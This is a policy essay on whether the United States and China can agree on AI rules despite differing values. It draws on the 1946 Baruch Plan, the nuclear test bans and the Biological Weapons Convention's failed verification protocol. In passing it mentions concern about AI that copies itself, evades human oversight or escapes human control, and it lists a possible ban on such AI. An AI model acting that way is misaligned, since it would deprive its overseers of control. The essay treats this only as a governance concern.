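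The team found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, but far more American discussion of it. Both countries worried about AI-written malware, while a separate American order restricted investment that might improve the cyber abilities of "countries of concern". That order reflects a conflict of interest, because the American government objected to China having the tools, whatever it thought of the tools themselves.

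The study probably overstates the prospects for agreement somewhat. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for common ground, and they did not formally measure how consistently different readers labelled the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive, and many of them came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

### The case that shared values are unnecessary

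In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argue that states can cooperate on AI without first agreeing about ethics. One of the five co-authors is Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel.

They first argue that some of the mistrust between China and the West comes from misunderstanding. For example, Western commentators often describe China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion people, but scholars who have studied it describe a set of separate schemes with different aims. Western accounts of Chinese indifference to privacy may also be out of date, since the Chinese government banned 100 apps in 2019 for privacy violations. Still, Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on privacy, so correcting the stereotype does not remove the difference.

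States don't need common rules for everything. Countries can weigh the trade-offs of AI in healthcare differently without hurting one another. But they do need common rules for automated targeting and for military software that reacts faster than people can, because one country's choice can drag others into a war.

Where common rules are necessary, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues say, governments can agree on practices without agreeing on the principles behind them. They cite Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements and the philosopher John Rawls's similar idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs support the same norm, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the example of human rights, which Buddhists and Western liberals can both defend despite very different ideas of the person. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also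 point to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that countries with different religions and political systems can agree on a rule about mass destruction. But it is a poor example for rival powers, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined it and the countries that did had none to give up.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also discuss two philosophical criticisms. Wong thought norms with many justifications might become too thin to mean anything, and Søraker considered whether such agreements would be fragile. The reply is that a norm is sturdier when each culture can support it from its own convictions, provided those convictions are real and nobody forces them on others. This seems right about a government's motive for keeping a rule, since the government does not have to accept another culture's philosophy. It answers the worry about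 thinness less well, since disputes over vague wording would remain.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

A more practical objection is that negotiators cannot ban harmful AI until they agree on what counts as harm. The earlier example, a ban on political falsehoods, seems realistic because views of persuasion differ. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American AI companies list mass persuasion among the dangerous abilities of their models. Chinese institutions say little about persuasion in those terms, but Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public.

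Rival powers could leave the subjects on which their values differ out of a treaty. A treaty on pathogens, for example, does not need to define healthy public debate. Disagreements about surveillance also do not always divide democracies from dictatorships. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that the European Union restricts facial recognition by the police, while American immigration officers are pushing to use more of it. He thinks the United States could end up closer to China than to most other Western democracies on government use of AI, and that the two might together resist limits on it. If so, they would be agreeing not to have a rule.

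Leaving subjects out of a treaty also has drawbacks. A treaty about pathogens would not protect people whom a government tracks with AI, and some will think it wrong to give that government the prestige of a joint agreement on "safe" AI. Supporters of a narrow treaty have to argue that preventing mass death outweighs these drawbacks, which is reasonable but also rests on a value judgement.

### Can a closed state be trusted?

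The other objection is that, even if a rule suits both sides, it would be hard to tell whether a closed state was keeping it. In an open society, journalists, courts, opposition politicians and disgruntled employees make it harder to keep a programme secret. In a closed one, foreigners may learn only what the government shows them or what satellites and spies can find. An open state that signs a treaty with a closed one therefore reveals more about its own conduct than it can learn about its partner's.

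The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier help show how this affects a treaty. A state gets 3 if both sides hold back and 5 if it cheats while its rival holds back. Suppose that a rival that detects the cheating races as well, so the cheat gets only 1. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, on average, which is less than 3 when *d* is more than one half. If the open state's press and courts give it a *d* of 0.7, cheating is worth 2.2 and it does better to comply. If *d* is only 0.2 for the closed state, cheating is worth 4.2, which is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint.

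Inspectors could raise the second figure, so in principle the problem is secrecy, not values. A dictatorship that admits inspectors may be easier to trust than a democracy that refuses them. But a government that stays in power partly by controlling information has an additional reason to refuse, and this is probably the strongest way in which political systems matter. Verification matters less in the assurance game, where neither side benefits from cheating on a partner that complies.

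Openness can also make a state's promises less reliable, because elections change governments and a new president can drop a predecessor's policy, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Negotiators from a closed state may reasonably ask how long an American promise will last.

People in other countries have limited trust in either the United States or China to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as an American sample. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. China's lower figure fits the objection, but the American figure is also well below half. Being seen as ahead in AI does not seem to be enough to win trust. The Next Web's *The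 world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in the Public First poll, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead, yet respondents did not trust it most.

### Which rules depend on contested values?

Both sides of the argument are easier to judge one rule at a time. The table lists rules in order, from those that depend heavily on contested values to those that hardly depend on them. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

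| Possible rule | What governments would have to agree on first | Main obstacle apart from values |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that spreads harmful political speech | Which speech is harmful | Governments want to influence opinion |
| No mass surveillance with AI | How much privacy the state owes people | Police and intelligence agencies use it |
| No weapons that choose human targets | Whether a machine may ever decide to kill, or only whether it makes too many mistakes | Military advantage |
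| No AI that mounts large cyberattacks by itself | That the damage is bad, which few dispute | Armed forces and spies want the tools |
| No AI able to escape human control | That people should stay in charge | Nobody has a reliable test |
| No AI help with designing pathogens | That epidemics are bad | Medical research needs much of the same knowledge |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | That a person should decide | Command systems are secret |

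The first two rules depend most on contested values, and neither concerns destructive AI. The objection about harm is therefore strongest against a general treaty on AI ethics and much weaker against a treaty on mass destruction. Autonomous weapons are the main exception. Some people object to a machine taking a life even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, while others care only about the mistakes. People disagree about this within every country, so the dispute does not neatly divide China from the United States.

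The last four rules are not equally easy to agree on, so common values can't be all that governments need. Werbach doubts that either Washington or Beijing would give up AI that finds unknown flaws in software or disrupts an enemy's systems, though both fear such attacks from others. Each country would lose a useful weapon, whereas their leaders' 2024 promise on nuclear launch required them to give up very little.

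ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' approach could perhaps be most useful for pathogen design. Governments could agree on a list of dangerous pathogens and require developers to stop their models from helping people make them. China could enforce the rule through its existing content controls, and the United States could enforce it by testing how much a model helps a novice. Neither would have to adopt the other's theory of why the help is wrong, but they would need to agree on what happens when a model passes one country's test and fails the other's.

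## Nuclear weapons: no agreement in 1946, treaties from 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, elections, religion and free speech throughout the Cold War. They could not agree on any limit to nuclear weapons in 1946, but in 1963 they signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests, and more treaties followed. Their values were opposed in both years, so something else must explain most of the change, although the Soviet Union had also changed since Stalin's rule.

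### The American plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states and asked it to propose ways to remove these weapons from national arsenals.

The American proposal started from the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two men who oversaw it. Its main authors were a panel of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The panel thought a ban policed by inspectors would fail. Nuclear power requires most of the same mines, refineries and reactors as bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended.

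The consultants wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any national uranium mine would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would start an arms race with a large lead.

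Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be hard to turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that other scientists criticized this idea soon after the plan was published, and that it has never worked in practice. So the most careful expert plan of the period relied partly on a technical mistake.

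President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American case. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. The plan he announced on 14 June 1946, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary, still promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, treats enforcement as his one major change. The consultants had left penalties out of the report to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, but Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council.

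Zaidi and Dafoe think some of Baruch's other changes mattered as well. He left mining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue.

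### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All states would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise, with its permanent members keeping their veto. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it had a reliable way to check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

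The simple games described earlier assume that both states start from the same position. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so carrying out an agreement in any order would have left one of them more exposed along the way. Even after the American plan was complete, the United States would have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not.

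On 30 December, the Commission approved a report based on American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) records Gromyko's objections. He said that the report failed to put control under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The vote took place in the Commission, which decided by majority, and not in the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe write. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, and the plan never became a treaty.

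Much of the argument was about the veto, perhaps more than the issue deserved. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the remaining states could act against it, or go to war, regardless of the Council's rules.

### What the scientists had agreed

The Commission's scientists were meanwhile able to agree, although the diplomats were not. At the end of July 1946 the political negotiators asked the Scientific and Technical Committee, which had one scientist from each of the 12 countries, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily through August and adopted their answer unanimously on 26 September.

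The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically infeasible. According to the report, safeguards on mines would not be too difficult, but plants producing concentrated nuclear fuel needed the most attention because a bomb-maker could use their product immediately.

The Soviet member, Dr Alexandrov, voted in favour with a reservation. He said the committee's information was "limited and incomplete", which made most of its conclusions hypothetical. This was fair, since the United States had published only part of what it knew. The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) took Alexandrov's signature as the first sign that Moscow might be softening its position.

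But the scientists had answered a narrower question than the one dividing their governments. They said they were not discussing whether control was politically feasible, and they recommended no particular system. Their unanimity did not settle the three disputes that the Commission's Australian chairman, Herbert Evatt, had identified in July: whether a ban could come without a wider control plan, what controls the plan should contain, and how it should fit into the UN. In December the Australian Delegation to the United Nations observed that Gromyko was raising these same points.

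Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors in October 1946 that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. Skobel'tsyn probably helped to change what Soviet diplomats said, but he did not change the crash programme to build a bomb, which Stalin had started in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his bombs too.

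American experts disagreed about how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

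*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Zaidi and Dafoe argue more specifically that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to a hostile power. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised negotiators could have overcome this problem.

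### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

By the mid-1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and fallout from tests had frightened the public. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954. A test ban required less of governments than the 1946 plans, since they could keep their weapons. It also raised the question of how one country could detect another's tests, which scientists could study.

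In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, spent seven weeks on that question in Geneva. They agreed that instruments could detect an explosion's pressure wave, its shock through the ground, its radio signal and its radioactive debris. A network of about 170 land stations and ten ships would have a good chance of identifying explosions as small as about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

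Underground tests were the hardest to identify. They release little debris, and a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The experts estimated that, even with the network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, but the experts left governments to decide how often and on whose orders.

Negotiations on a test ban opened that October, but the scientific agreement soon broke down. The conference had relied heavily on measurements from one American underground test. New tests gave weaker signals than expected, which suggested that the network could identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity. Soviet scientists disputed the American conclusions, and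 the two sides submitted separate statements at the end of a technical meeting in late 1959.

The governments then bargained over the number of inspections. The United States at one point wanted about 20 a year but had lowered this to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as potential spies, offered two or three.

A simplified example shows how the choice between seven and three inspections a year affects the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose seismographs record 70 suspicious events in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random. Seven visits would have about a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three visits about a 20% chance. Whether either figure would deter a country from cheating depends on how much it hopes to gain from testing.

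### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspections. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could watch for explosions with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed within the tester's borders. Khrushchev accepted the idea of a limited ban in July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks.

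The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force in October 1963. India joined, but China and France refused. China began testing in the atmosphere with its first bomb in October 1964, and France resumed atmospheric tests in 1966. The parties have largely kept to the ban, although some underground tests leaked debris. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place underground.

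The 1963 treaty's limits are hard to explain, because the tests it banned were both the easiest to detect and the least necessary to the armed forces. American military chiefs supported it on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme. The treaty therefore fits both the view that verification decided the outcome and the view that military interest did.

### What had changed

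The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. This agreement was about as close to the assurance game as agreements between rivals get. It restricted no weapons and required no inspectors, since either side would notice if the other stopped answering.

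Satellites reduced the need to let foreign inspectors in. American satellites were photographing Soviet territory from 1960, and Soviet satellites were soon photographing the United States. The first American satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions went up a week after the 1963 test ban took effect, so satellites mattered less to that treaty than is sometimes supposed. They were essential by 1972, when the two countries signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance. But launchers were much easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile, and both sides responded to the freeze by fitting more warheads to each missile.

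Rough parity between the United States and the Soviet Union also helps explain the 1972 agreements, because neither side had to accept a permanently inferior position. It cannot explain the 1963 treaty, which was signed when the United States still had several times as many warheads.

Domestic politics both helped and hindered agreement. Public fear of fallout made a ban on atmospheric tests popular, but Kennedy doubted that two thirds of the Senate would accept a complete test ban with only a few inspections. Stalin's death in 1953 probably mattered too. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had been succeeded in 1945, the new leaders might have been more accommodating towards Washington.

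Washington and Moscow also both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire any and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. India objected to this division and never joined. China joined in 1992.

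### Did the scientists make the difference?

Adler (1992) credits American arms-control thinkers with spreading their ideas abroad, and his best example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. These thinkers argued that defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. When American officials put this to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty, which was based on the American argument. In between, American and Soviet scientists repeatedly discussed missile defence at private meetings, including the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957.

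Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows these contacts in more detail, using Soviet sources that Western scholars could not see during the Cold War. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs as a partial substitute for inspectors, and Khrushchev later offered to accept three. Evangelista argues that the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that a scientist who did persuade the leader could change it quickly. In the United States, scientists could reach many more officials, but each had less power to get a policy adopted.

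The opposing view is that states used scientists' ideas when it suited them. Khrushchev rejected a limited test ban when the West proposed one in 1959, although the same basic science was available. He accepted one after the Cuban missile crisis, while he was quarrelling with China. By 1972 both governments also had a financial reason to avoid a race in missile defences, and Moscow had reason to fear that the Americans would win one. Scientists also disagreed with one another. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, testified against the 1963 treaty.

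The later history of test bans supports the sceptics. Scientists from many countries spent years developing a seismic network, and detecting underground tests became much easier. Governments adopted a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. It has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, India has not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

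Scientists seem to have affected what the agreements contained. Without the work on detection, negotiators in 1963 would have had much less reason to exempt underground tests from the ban. There is less evidence that scientists determined when governments were ready to sign. Adler and Evangelista study episodes in which scientists' ideas had some success, but the record also includes the unanimous committee of 1946, which was not followed by an agreement.

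### How well the treaties lasted

| Agreement | What it restricted | How the parties checked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspections | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
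| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
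| New START, 2010 | Long-range warheads and launchers | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

The INF Treaty was the most ambitious of these in one respect, because it eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, which had built many missiles of this kind. Verification had worked for years, but it could not keep either government in the treaty once that government no longer thought it worthwhile.

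New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. President Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the two governments did not agree on a new treaty. The expiry left the two countries, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, with no treaty limiting their long-range forces. Washington wants a future agreement to include China, which refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

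### How AI differs as an object of control

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 treats the atomic problem as manageable because it had physical boundaries. It argues that uranium was indispensable for bombs, and that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI is closer to that harder case because people can copy software almost for free. Proposals to control AI through advanced chips depend on those chips being as indispensable to AI as uranium was to bombs.

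Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early nuclear years for lessons about technologies such as AI, list several other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments owned nuclear technology at the start, while private companies lead in AI and much of the research is public. AI already has great economic value across many industries, which atomic energy lacked in 1946, so strict controls would do more economic harm. States can detect a nuclear test or see missiles being deployed without their rival's help, but AI produces no equally clear sign.

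AI accidents may also be harder to prevent than nuclear ones, because AI systems, unlike bombs, adapt. They may be harder to imagine in advance, too. Everyone in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but governments may have to decide on rules for AI before anything comparable has happened.

Some differences between 1946 and today favour agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know far more about one another than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their rivalry is less zero-sum. The first point probably still holds, but the second looks weaker now that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

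Zaidi and Dafoe's point about strategic value matters most for anyone hoping to repeat the 1972 agreements. Once a country has enough protected nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little strategic value. Both superpowers already had enough when they froze the number of their launchers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being worth having, so a government that accepted a freeze might be giving up a growing advantage.

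## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty that bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. That same year, the United States and the Soviet Union began to rely on satellites to check their limits on missile launchers. But satellite images cannot show whether a plant makes vaccines or anthrax for bombs, or what the computers in a data centre are doing. The BWC is therefore a useful guide to how reliable a promise about AI might be if nobody could check it.

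### How the ban came about

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought them slow, hard to aim and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had also warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that if the United States perfected these weapons, it would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale. Following his advice meant giving up little that the armed forces valued highly.

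Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which mattered more to armies. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. The convention's ban depends on purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax that would be illegal in a weapons programme. This wording remains useful because it covers viruses designed with AI as well as natural ones. But an inspector would have to judge the purpose of a laboratory's work, the same problem that the American consultants of 1946 had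 seen with uranium plants.

The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors, and the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons, did not insist on them. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the BWC in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, ran much of it. The programme worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and by the highest estimates employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said a plant he had run in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax powder within a year of war breaking out.

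In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found their account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk. His team counted at least 66 deaths, while New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll above 100. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, which pointed to a leak. Even a very good scientist had needed access to the city to get the answer right.

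Most of what the West learned about the programme's scale came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek reached the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's biological sites. *Arms Control* (1993), a report by the American government auditor GAO, expressed hope that these visits might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. Teams toured civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. President Putin has since gone back to denying that the programme ever existed, according to New Paradigms Forum.

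The Soviet government cheated on the convention on a vast scale, and for years it ran little risk that anyone could prove it, as people who distrust closed states would predict. The American response is harder to fit into a prisoner's dilemma. When the United States learned the extent of the Soviet programme, it did not restart its own, presumably because it still saw little use for biological weapons.

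Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were cheating. Alibek wrote that he thought so until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Earlier inspections might have removed one justification for the Soviet effort, though the leaders who expanded it within a few years of signing the convention may have wanted the weapons regardless.

### What the VEREX experts concluded

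In September 1991 the parties set up a group of governmental experts, which diplomats called VEREX (for "verification experts"), to examine how they could verify compliance. Any party could take part, and the group met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. Its members represented their governments. For example, a senior verification official at the US arms control agency led the American team, according to FAS (1993). The group adopted its findings by consensus, so the governments had agreed to them too, at least as a statement of the science.

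The experts had good reason to want a new system, because the existing one was voluntary and few governments used it. Parties had promised to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but by 1993 only 12 of more than 130 had done so in all seven rounds, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assessed 21 possible measures. Some require no site visit, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports, taking satellite photographs and having each government declare its relevant sites. For others, inspectors would visit a site to interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or carry out medical examinations. The experts' criteria included how well each measure could separate banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

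They then examined five combinations of measures. If a plant declares that it makes a cattle vaccine, an inspector can compare the size of its tanks with its sales, question the staff and test a sample. None of these steps would prove much alone, but if the plant had huge tanks and no customers, its operators would have to explain why.

The experts agreed that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the BWC. They thought some combinations of measures would make it easier to tell banned from permitted work, and that some measures would strengthen the treaty. They worried about cost and the difficulty of identifying germs, and noted that many measures would first need agreed lists of dangerous agents, which were hard to draw up. They had some encouraging evidence on trade secrets from two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one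 by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

The VEREX experts agreed that verification could help, but they did not say how much it would have to help to justify a treaty.

### The protocol and the American rejection

Unusually, a single objector could not block a conference on the experts' report, because one would be held if a majority of the parties asked for it. The conference met in 1994 and created a new negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate was to draw on the VEREX findings and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Negotiations on this protocol began in 1995.

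By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with many disputed passages still in brackets. Tóth, who also chaired these talks, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under his text, governments would declare certain sites, and a new international organisation would visit a random selection of them and investigate suspected violations. When negotiators met that July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the text as the basis for a final decision.

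On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it in a speech that the State Department published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that no amendment could save it, and gave several reasons:

- **Detection.** The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would see a sample of a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Even the most intrusive inspections that American officials could imagine would not yield reliable information.
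- **Defence secrets.** The United States had the most extensive programme of defence against biological attack that any participant had described, and so the most to lose from exposure.
- **Trade secrets.** Something as simple as a plant's capacity could reveal a company's market and profits to its competitors.
- **Export controls.** Some governments wanted an end to the Australia Group, an arrangement among exporting countries to restrict sales of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons.
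- **Ratification.** The text did not meet conditions that American officials thought necessary for Senate approval.

Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and declares 500 of them, and inspectors visit 100 of the declared sites at random each year. Each declared site has a 20% chance of a visit that year, but a government planning to cheat would use one of the 9,500 undeclared sites, which have no chance of a random visit.

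Defenders of the protocol could reply that it allowed investigations of undeclared sites. If a spy or defector pointed to one, inspectors could demand to see it, and the government would also have to explain why it had not declared it. Mahley answered that the protocol exempted so many kinds of laboratory from declaration that a cheat could work in one without breaking the rules on declaring sites. American officials saw no solution, because declaration rules broad enough to catch the cheat would also expose American defence work.

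James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, agreed that the protocol was imperfect. But two weeks before the rejection, he told a congressional hearing that completing it would improve American security, according to the State Department's record of the hearing, Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The two ambassadors disagreed partly about how much detection is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state that could gain 5 by cheating, compared with 3 from mutual restraint, needed a detection risk above 50% to be deterred. If it could gain only 3.5 by cheating, a risk above 20% would be enough. Weak inspections may therefore deter only governments that are mildly tempted to cheat, and Mahley was mostly talking about determined ones.

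Values explain little of this split. America's European allies shared its political beliefs and supported the protocol. They also had drug companies to protect, so the size and secrecy of American defence work probably explain the split better. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but they would understandably not have wanted foreign inspectors to see it.

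The United States may not deserve all the blame. Some states were holding out for concessions on export controls, and critics of the protocol argue that the talks would have failed anyway. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the session, reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing Tóth's text only to score political points, knowing that the United States was about to reject it. The US rejection meant that these states' willingness to accept the protocol was never tested.

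VEREX got further than the scientists of 1946 did. The experts' agreement led to a negotiating mandate within about a year and a nearly complete draft within eight years. But the experts could not settle whether a partial check was worth its drawbacks, because those would differ from one government to another.

### Accusations that nobody can settle

After 2001 the parties mostly exchanged views at annual meetings. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. Russia became the first country to ask the Security Council for an investigation under the BWC. The proposal needed nine votes, but only Russia and China voted in favour. India abstained. The United States has also raised doubts about China's compliance, in a government report described by the Washington Times (2025). Without inspectors,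 governments have no agreed way to disprove a false accusation, and they can dismiss a true one as propaganda.

Later in 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the BWC, with verification back on the agenda. The group decides by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for a network of civil society groups, writes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text of the group's report. Any of them can still reopen a passage until they adopt the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures.

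The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the talks succeed, progress on verification would be modest, because the draft would create another working group to discuss it, more than 30 years after VEREX finished.

### President Trump's AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol. The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant", according to Responsible Statecraft, and Russia has long said it wants a binding protocol with verification.

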